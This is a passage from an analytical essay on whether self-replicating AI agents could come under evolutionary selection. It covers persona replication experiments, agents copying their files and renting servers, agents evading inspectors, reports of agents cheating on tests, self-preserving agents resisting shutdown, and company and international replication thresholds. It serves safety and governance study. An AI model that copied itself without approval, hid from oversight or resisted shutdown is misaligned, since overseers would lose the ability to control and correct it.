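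Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to a different way of spreading. He wrote that if the personas were still uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. The wave may have ended too early to test this fairly. According to *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026), OpenAI trained its models not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users tried to move their personas to other companies' models, but the copies usually weren't very faithful.

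The experiment tested whether a persona could do better with technical help. The researchers first trained a version of GPT-4o to favour an "awakened" persona from Reddit. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should keep, and the researchers trained an ordinary copy of GPT-4o on 50 conversations based on its answers. Without any prompt describing the persona, the new model preferred that identity to six alternatives by 1.38 points, while ordinary GPT-4o disfavoured it by 1.08 points on the same scale.

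The persona also tried to tell its own answers from its successor's. When both models had the persona's written prompt, the persona was right 58% of the time, which isn't reliably better than guessing. But the prompt may explain most of the similarity. When ordinary GPT-4o had the same prompt and no extra training, the persona mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own 78% of the time. Without the prompt, the persona could tell the trained successor's answers from its own 98% of the time. The experiment therefore shows some inheritance over one generation, but it had no competing variants or selection.

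### Personality self-replicators

An agent that can copy its own files wouldn't need users to post seeds. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents that became very popular in early 2026. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. That is about a thousand times the size of Ray's original program, but the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters are about 20 million times larger than the agent's text. An agent wouldn't have to copy any weights. It could copy its text files to another server and start a second agent there, and both could keep using a company's model over the internet.

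In the essay's simplest example, which is harmless, a user asks an agent to copy itself, and the agent does so overnight using the user's account. It would be more worrying if the user stopped paying attention, or if the agent found a way to pay for the server on its own. The essay describes a threat rather than an observed outbreak, and the harm it predicts is more like that of computer viruses than human extinction.

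These agents would easily meet the conditions of variation and inheritance. Every new note is a possible mutation, a copy starts with all its parent's notes, and agents could combine files from several lineages. Nobody has shown a population of them in which some lineages outgrow others without human help.

Selection among such agents would at first act on their instructions and notes rather than on the model's weights. But agents can switch models. If one company's model refused to help with copying and another's helped, the lineages that switched to the second model would leave more copies, and selection would act on dispositions in the weights as well.

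## What could stop selection from acting on autonomous systems

Even if agents can copy themselves, their values might not evolve. Agents could pass their goals on unchanged to every copy and successor. For example, an agent might refuse to switch to a model that would help it copy itself if the new model would also change its goal. One group of agents could also stop all the others from multiplying. People could keep control of copying, or lose that control and still reward the systems that behave well.

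### Preserving goals across successors

Omohundro argued that capable agents would protect their goals, because their future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it. Suppose an agent whose goal is to map stars maps 100 a year and could change its goal to writing poetry. The agent would judge the change by its present goal and refuse, because it would map 100 fewer stars a year, however much its future self might enjoy the poetry.

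*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument holds. The agents in the paper can rewrite their own goals at any time. This ability is harmless only if an agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges that future by its current goal. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the maximum score. If it judged the future by its new goal, it would use the bug and stop caring about chess.

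Developers might also be able to remove an agent's incentive to protect its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes agents that rate their options as if their goal would stay the same, even when an update is coming, so they would gain nothing by blocking the update.

Present-day agents can lose a goal by continuing another agent's work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) describes tests in which models were told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent messages that pushed them toward low-emission companies. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps. But several of the others drifted when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. An agent that starts with its parent's notes could inherit a changed goal in the same way.

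A record of past work can also preserve an old goal. When the researchers changed the instructions partway through from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal.

Further training can also erode a model's values. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe with each step of training on data they had generated themselves. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents that kept adapting after release quickly dropped constraints they had learned in training. These experiments measured behaviour rather than final goals, but they suggest that preserving values exactly would take deliberate effort.

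Even perfectly preserving goals wouldn't end selection if lineages already had different ones. Bostrom notes that a few existing individuals who care only about multiplying could still take over if every new mutation were blocked. He also doubts that anyone could prevent all changes from learning or combining mental modules, except perhaps in a completely static society that banned experiments.

### Trusting an equally capable successor

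An agent that wants to preserve its goal also has to know whether a successor will keep that goal. It can't check all of the successor's decisions in advance, because a successor that is better at solving problems will find solutions the agent didn't think of. The agent therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning in general.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that this is surprisingly hard for agents that rely on mathematical proof. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose a parent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor will act only when it can prove that an action is safe. The parent then has to prove this for every possible action:

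if the successor can prove that the action is safe, then the action is safe

If the parent and its successor use the same axioms, the parent has to prove that anything it can prove is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable from these axioms, then P is true", it can also prove P. So if the parent could prove, for every action, that a proof of the action's safety means the action is safe, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

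The parent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but the next successor's axioms would have to be weaker still. A lineage that started with ten levels of axioms would run out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but didn't consider the underlying problem solved.

The obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for these agents. In one, an agent that chooses its whole plan at once has no reason to prefer a plan that involves modifying itself. This result assumes that outcomes depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. A market that charges for every token, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built, would break that assumption, because an agent could gain by rewriting itself to think less.

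A second result covers the more realistic case of agents that make one decision at a time. But it assumes that an agent's decisions never work against one another, and Demski and colleagues admit that the agent's trust in itself then rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

Self-improving systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests, not proofs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when a system changes the way it makes improvements, developers have to recheck any earlier guarantees. Small risks add up over many redesigns. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the system's goal, the goal would have only a 37% chance of lasting through 100 of them. A lineage could avoid this risk by making only exact copies of itself, but it would then be unable to adapt.

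### One lineage or coalition in charge

Selection between lineages would also stop if one group could prevent the others from multiplying. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI or a moral code that nearly everyone enforced.

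A large coalition might not stop selection if it has rivals outside it. Suppose a coalition has 90% of the world's computing power but grows by only 8% a generation because it spends some of its income on things other than growth. If the outsiders grow by 10%, they will overtake it after about 120 generations, or 20 years at 60 days each. In Bostrom's words, selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". To prevent this, the coalition would have to stop the outsiders from growing or give up the spending that slows it down.

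AI could make a singleton last much longer than any human government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI as capable as people could preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and that institutions run by such AI could pursue those values for millions of years. This is partly because computers can correct errors. If each of three copies of a record had an independent 1% chance of an error in a given bit, a majority vote would get that bit wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The institution would also need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger.

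AI lineages might be unusually good at forming such a coalition. Shulman argues that superorganisms made of related copies could help solve global coordination problems, but that their internal coordination would also make them more likely to override human values.

Exact preservation or a singleton could preserve bad values as well as good ones. A lineage that wanted only to count the grains of sand on Boracay would keep that goal as faithfully as one that wanted people to flourish. Bostrom warns that when a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it and its people may leave, but nothing outside a singleton could correct it in this way. Stopping evolution therefore makes the values in charge at the time more important.

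### Bodies and cancer

An animal's body is a natural example of a coalition that limits reproduction among its members. Nearly all its cells come from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes, which usually reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm. A skin cell that multiplies in ways that harm the body therefore doesn't help its genes spread in the long run. The body also enforces limits, since cells normally divide only when they get the right signals, many damaged cells destroy themselves, and immune cells kill some of the rest.

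Biologists call it a *major transition* when independent units merge into a new kind of individual. Müller and colleagues warn of "a new major transition in evolution" in the full title of their paper on evolvable AI, and Szathmáry told the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that such a transition could lead to AI replacing or dominating humans.

The body's controls sometimes fail, and the result is cancer. Mutations let a cell keep dividing despite the signals that normally stop it, and its descendants then compete with other cells inside the body. Treatment may kill most of a tumour but leave resistant cells, from which it grows back. Most cancers die with their host, but one that affects dogs has passed from animal to animal for thousands of years.

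In a coalition of AI agents, a copy would act like a cancer if it kept its earnings and rented servers for its own descendants. If it could leave the coalition's computers, it could outlive the coalition, as a transmissible dog cancer outlives each dog it infects. A coalition could guard against this in ways a body can't, by comparing files exactly and regularly restarting every member from one verified copy. But restarting would also erase useful learning, and checking only the weights would miss changes in an agent's notes.

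### Human control of copying

Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep "absolute and complete" centralised control of copying, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier proposal for physical robots, would allow them to reproduce only in special centres. Staff there could count the robots, limit how many were made each day, test new ones before release and shut down the whole process with a kill switch.

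Software is harder to confine than physical machines, because copying a file doesn't require a factory. Controlling data centres would restrict large models, but not small ones that run on household devices.

Müller and colleagues insist on complete control because partial control selects for the ability to escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 10,000 agents have escaped and 10 of them are good at hiding. In each round, inspectors shut down 60% of the ordinary agents and 20% of the good hiders, and then every survivor makes one copy. The number of good hiders grows by 60% per round, while the number of ordinary agents falls by 20%.

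| Round | Ordinary agents | Hidden agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3,274 | 105 | 3,378 |
| 9 | 1,341 | 687 | 2,028 |
| 15 | 351 | 11,529 | 11,881 |

Anyone who watched only the total would think for nine rounds that the inspections were working.

Imperfect control can still succeed. If the inspectors also caught 55% of the hidden agents, both populations would shrink and eventually die out, unless a variant that was even better at hiding appeared first. Vaccinators never reached everyone at risk of smallpox, but they eradicated it by keeping its reproduction number, the average number of new infections per case, below one. People would have to do the same for every variant of AI agent. That is a very demanding standard, and smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated.

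Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban self-replicating agents, but he expects some to escape eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. He thinks the result would be a lasting contest that neither side wins, as with computer viruses, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He accepts that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but argues that escaped AI would face well-behaved AI as well as people.

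The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while AI needs people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, but an AI lineage with its own power stations and chip factories could survive without us. It would be more like a competitor, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that efficient self-replicators would sooner or later divert resources that people need to live. A lasting contest between people and AI wouldn't stop selection, because each new defence would favour the agents that could get around it.

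The two sides also disagree about how soon to act. Müller and colleagues had written that a "Wuhan moment" for AI might be near, and Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues accept this but say they meant that people already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to humans, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes before the pandemic. That is a good argument for early regulation, but it doesn't show how close the danger is.

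### Rewarding good conduct after control ends

If people lost control of copying, they could still try to make good conduct advantageous. This would change what selection favours without stopping it. Bostrom suggests taxing efficient ways of life that have no value in themselves and subsidising the ones we care about. He prefers this to a ban because society could still use the efficient ones where they were most productive.

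The same method could work for honesty. Suppose honest agents have a fitness of 1.10 and cheats 1.20, and there are equal numbers of each. A tax that takes 0.05 from each cheat's fitness and gives it to the honest agents would bring both to 1.15. If only 100 agents in 1,000 were honest, a tax of 0.01 would equalize their fitness, because each honest agent would receive the tax from nine cheats. The policy could therefore rescue honesty even after it had become rare.

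Inspection mistakes make this harder. If inspectors mistook 10% of those 900 cheats for honest agents, 90 of the 190 agents that got the subsidy would be cheats, and the tax would have to roughly double. The cheats that passed would collect the subsidy on top of their profits from cheating. If their copies inherited the ability to pass, cheats of this type would spread, as display systems do in Lo and Zhao's model.

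People would also need some way to collect the tax. They might still run the banks, courts and power companies that agents depended on, but their influence would shrink as agents found substitutes. Bostrom warns that powerful agents could rob the others or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. He doubts that voluntary spending would replace the tax, since each person who wanted the valued types to survive could leave others to pay.

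Competition between countries could also undermine the policy. If one country taxed cheating agents and another welcomed them, the agents would move their business to the second, whose economy might then grow faster. To prevent this, countries would have to agree on a common tax and enforce it against any that refused. At least for AI, such an agreement would need some of the powers of a singleton, but its members could include limits on those powers from the start.

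## Which thresholds would mark the transition

Countries that agreed to tax agents that cheat, or to ban agents that copy themselves, would need to know when to act. Selection on AI values would start to escape human control once agents with some disposition, such as self-preservation, left more copies than agents without it, and the difference didn't depend on anyone's approval.

### Measuring the effect directly

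Researchers could compare two groups of agents that differ only in one disposition, such as self-preservation, and count the copies each group makes without human approval. Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose ordinary agents make 1.2 copies each on average and self-preserving agents make 1.26, or 5% more. If copies occur at random at these average rates, researchers would need about 5,400 agents in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a 50% advantage, they would need only about 65 in each group.

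Selection on a 5% reproductive advantage starts to outweigh chance at an effective population size of only about 10, so it could change a population long before anyone could prove it was happening, especially if some agents were hiding. People would have to rely partly on indirect signs.

### Four indirect measures

One measure of the transition is the share of copying that depends on the agents' own conduct, called *a* in the earlier formula. In one example, self-preservation spread once *a* passed one sixth. A company could estimate *a* by recording who or what decided on each launch, though this is harder when decisions are shared. For example, a person may set a budget and an agent may choose when to spend it. Counting temporary sub-agents could also make the estimate far too high. If an agent starts 100 of them for an hour and keeps nothing from them, they add nothing to the next generation.

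A second measure is whether the reproduction number, R, is above 1 without human money, accounts or repairs. Small outbreaks can be a misleading guide to R. With an R of 1.2 and random copying, a lineage that starts with one escaped agent still has about a 69% chance of dying out. With an R of 0.9, the lineage is certain to die out, but it will include ten agents on average, counting the first.

Restoration capacity would be easier to test. An operator could shut down every instance in an isolated test system, count how many came back without help, then repeat the test with engineers helping. If 150 instances came back without help and 1,000 came back with it, the ratio would be 0.15. In Lo and Zhao's example, selection stopped favouring any service to people at a ratio of about 0.20, but that threshold depends on how often shared failures happen.

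Finally, heritable variation must be large enough for selection to outweigh chance. Researchers could check this by comparing parents with their copies and counting independent lineages.

### Why no single threshold is enough

A population can cross any one of these thresholds without crossing the others. A worm that copies itself perfectly could have an R of 5 but no heritable variation, so its dispositions would never evolve. Agents that pay for their own servers but all use one company's model could have an R above 1 but no restoration capacity, because the company could stop them all by cutting off access. Automatic restart software might bring back 90% of a data centre's instances after a power cut, even though none of them could launch a new one.

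Values can also affect fitness while R is well below 1. Suppose people launch an average of 0.7 copies of each agent, and each agent launches another 0.4 by itself. R is then 0.4, so the population would collapse without people. But if self-preserving agents launch 10% more copies of their own, they average 1.14 copies in total, compared with 1.10 for the others. This gives self-preservation a selection coefficient of about 0.036, even though people could still end the population by withdrawing their support. An R above 1 matters because withdrawing support would no longer be enough to end the population.

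### The likely order, and how sudden it would be

Some heritable variation already exists among fine-tuned models and in agents' notes. The share of copying that depends on agents will probably rise next, because letting agents launch copies saves companies work and needs no technical breakthrough. An R above 1 seems further off, since no published test shows an agent supporting itself for months. But a criminal's worm could reach that level while ordinary companies still approved every launch.

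The ability to recover fully from a worldwide failure is probably the last threshold AI systems would reach, because it might require control of power stations and hardware. The ratio of autonomous to human capacity could pass a critical value much earlier, particularly if there were more AI systems than engineers could restore.

The effect on values would mostly be gradual. In the simple formula for mixed control, the selection coefficient changes linearly with *a*. A company could raise *a* overnight by dropping its approval requirement, but dispositions might still take dozens or hundreds of generations to spread.

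A small change in R could greatly change the population's size. After 50 generations, 1,000 agents would shrink to about 77 if R were 0.95 and grow to about 11,500 if it were 1.05. A slight fall in server prices could therefore cause what looks like a sudden outbreak, even if the agents hadn't changed.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues say that the self-replication shown in recent tests allows a transition to uncontrolled evolution, even though the ability didn't evolve. They also warn that self-accelerating feedback makes any timescale uncertain. That uncertainty is a good reason not to assume that the transition will be slow, but it also makes their urgency hard to test. The replication tests mainly show that copying has become easier, and give little information about income, survival or inheritance.

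### Rana and Singh's proposal

In their July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks on AI. It would examine the whole agent system, including its tools and memory, for five properties:

- It can replicate or create instances autonomously.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and can be inherited.
- It can vary, for instance by rewriting itself or merging models.
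- Rewards, benchmarks, profits, survival or success at evasion can select among its variants.
- It can act on its environment through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

In Continual Harness, a 2026 system, an agent revises its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory during one continuous run. Developers can update its model during the run without resetting the environment. The system has persistence and variation, but a single agent that keeps changing itself isn't yet a population.

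Apart from access to the environment, the five properties are close to Lewontin's conditions, and they are similarly easy to satisfy. An ordinary AI office assistant might meet all five by starting sub-agents, keeping notes, editing its own instructions, competing for customers and using a browser. Rana and Singh ask for measurable thresholds, but their list has no numbers that would distinguish this assistant from a population whose dispositions are evolving.

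The proposed limits on release are more concrete. Agents could not acquire cloud computers autonomously or deploy themselves unsupervised. They would run in isolated environments, and every variant would have a revocable digital signature. Developers would need independent logs of high-risk actions. They would also run shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions unlike those in training.

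If developers enforced the ban on acquiring cloud computers, agents would lose the most obvious way to pay for copies. The ban would do less to stop a criminal who ran a public model and ignored the signatures, or a worm that stole computing power.

The most useful part may be the call for *lineage records*, which would require developers of high-impact agents to track system prompts, memories, tool libraries, added weights, model merges, reward models and deployment settings. If developers also recorded who approved each copy and tested each generation's dispositions, researchers could use the records to estimate *a*, heritability and effective population size. The gaps in Hugging Face's voluntary records suggest that many developers won't keep lineage records unless they are required to.

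### What the companies' rules cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once gave autonomous replication or autonomy a more prominent place in their safety policies than they do now.

Anthropic used to require stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024, it replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that would prompt further testing and faster preparation. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had come to believe that the levels of this ability it first considered didn't require its next safety standard.

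The version that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds, none of them specific to replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The misalignment threshold is the most relevant here because it covers AI systems that could manipulate how their successors are trained and deployed. Such manipulation could distort selection even if people still formally approved every release.

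OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as surviving, replicating, resisting shutdown, acquiring resources and committing illegal activities that together cause severe harm. OpenAI had previously tracked this as part of "model autonomy", but the 2025 version made it a research category because the threat model wasn't mature enough.

The definition could easily miss the start of selection. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so 1,000 agents that quietly paid for their own copies wouldn't qualify. The definition also excludes replication that uses abilities from other tracked categories. A worm that spread by hacking would therefore fall under the cybersecurity category, whose thresholds don't measure reproduction.

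OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds three tiers for loss of control, most of which it calls exploratory. The top tier's examples include a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. But that tier describes a model that outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects. Dogariu and Pouwelse's program managed its own copying without any language model, so agents might reproduce well before they reached this tier.

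In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated to 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation and monitoring. It says staff should pause the activity that triggered a highest-priority alert if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

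These measures could keep R low inside the company, because an agent that staff stop within hours has little time to set up copies. The measures aren't replication thresholds, though, and they don't offer this protection once an agent is running on someone else's computers.

Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a separate domain for autonomy (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). Its critical level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. That is close to a measure of whether R could be positive without human help, but it doesn't establish whether R was above 1.

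Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It assesses agency and tool use as abilities that contribute to several risks. The company's February 2025 update addressed signs of instrumental reasoning that might let a model undermine human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the April 2026 update an improvement but says that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

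Automated research now gets much of the attention that replication once did. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which came out of an expert workshop, proposes two thresholds for it, with measurable indicators. Such thresholds could show when AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, but not who decides how many successors to run.

### European and international limits

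The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replicating models among the possible risks from the most capable general-purpose AI. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act, makes loss of control one of four main risks they must assess. But companies define their own risk tiers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code, and its tiers for loss of control have no figure for reproduction or heritability.

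The 2024 Beijing statement is stricter than the companies' thresholds. Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This red line also better matches the distinction between human-controlled and autonomous copying, because it depends on who approves the copy.

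The statement isn't binding, and its wording is open to dispute. Researchers who tell an agent to copy itself in a laboratory have approved the attempt, but success still shows that the agent might do it elsewhere without approval. Selection would also continue despite approval if an agent's conduct still determined how many copies it could afford.

### METR's decision on a replication threshold

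METR introduced the concept of autonomous replication and adaptation, according to Longterm Wiki. METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate threshold for rogue replication. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities probably couldn't shut down hidden clusters of agents, but that testing for adaptation and general autonomy mattered more.

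This makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Rogue agents would need those broader abilities to stay hidden, earn money and keep up with better-funded systems. A model that had them could also do harm without copying itself, for instance by sabotaging research inside an AI company.

Later tests show that copying has become less of an obstacle. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that grades self-replication by level, ranks copying a file to another machine as harder than copying it within one machine. Eight leading models succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task, but none got past level 2 on either of the benchmark's two scales. Its "R-score" measures performance on the test and is not a reproduction number. By 2026, agents in other tests were spreading by breaking into computers.

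METR has since assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that in February and March 2026 these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and such cheating makes any threshold based on test scores less reliable.

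These results mostly support METR's original priorities. If many models can copy themselves under easy conditions, another pass-or-fail copying test won't distinguish the dangerous ones very well. Steady income and long survival are still missing, and both depend heavily on general autonomy.

But the results strengthen the case for counting unapproved copies in the real world. A population of fairly weak agents could start to evolve long before it could cause the kind of catastrophe METR was concerned about, and a test of the most capable models might never include the agents that were multiplying.

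### What existing rules don't measure

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Some policies look beyond capabilities. Anthropic, for example, also examines its models' propensities, meaning what they tend to do. But none of the company, EU or international limits described here tests whether agents that inherit a disposition leave more copies than agents that don't.

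Two models with identical scores on every replication test would appear equally dangerous, but one might leave twice as many copies because it resisted shutdown. Developers could discover this difference only by combining tests of the models' dispositions with records of their copies. They would need records from several generations to see whether the disposition was spreading.

| Threshold | How to measure it | Evidence in late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
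|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition increases the number of unapproved copies | Compare similar agents with and without it | Clear for simple programs in simulations, but not for AI agents in the open world | Whether researchers could follow enough agents |
| Agents' conduct affects enough of the copying to outweigh human selection | Record who or what decided on each lasting copy | No good estimate of the share, though agents already start helpers | How to count decisions that people and agents share |
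| R is above 1 without human help | Follow agents until they stop, and count their working copies | Success in simplified copying tests, but no agent shown to support itself for months | Income, and how quickly people would find and stop the agents |
| Autonomous restoration is high relative to human restoration | Run shutdown drills with and without engineers | No suitable measurements, and a critical ratio of about 0.20 in one invented example | How often shared failures happen, and how accurately people target their help |
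| Heritable variation is large enough for selection to outweigh chance | Test parents and copies, and trace their lineages | Some traits persist across model generations, but lineage records are incomplete | How heritable agents' dispositions are, and how many lineages reproduce independently |
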